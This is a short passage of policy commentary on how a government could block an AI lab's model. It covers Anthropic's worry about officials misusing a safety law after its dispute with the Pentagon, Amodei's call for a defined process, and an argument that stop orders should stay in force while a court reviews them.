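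The power to stop a lab is the most valuable feature of an outside check and also the easiest to abuse. After its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic has some reason to fear that officials would use a safety law to punish it. Amodei therefore wants the government to follow a defined process before it blocks a model. An agency with fixed thresholds, and a court that reviews its orders quickly, would reduce that risk. But the order should stay in force while the court decides, because otherwise a lab that is sure of its own safety could keep training during the appeal.
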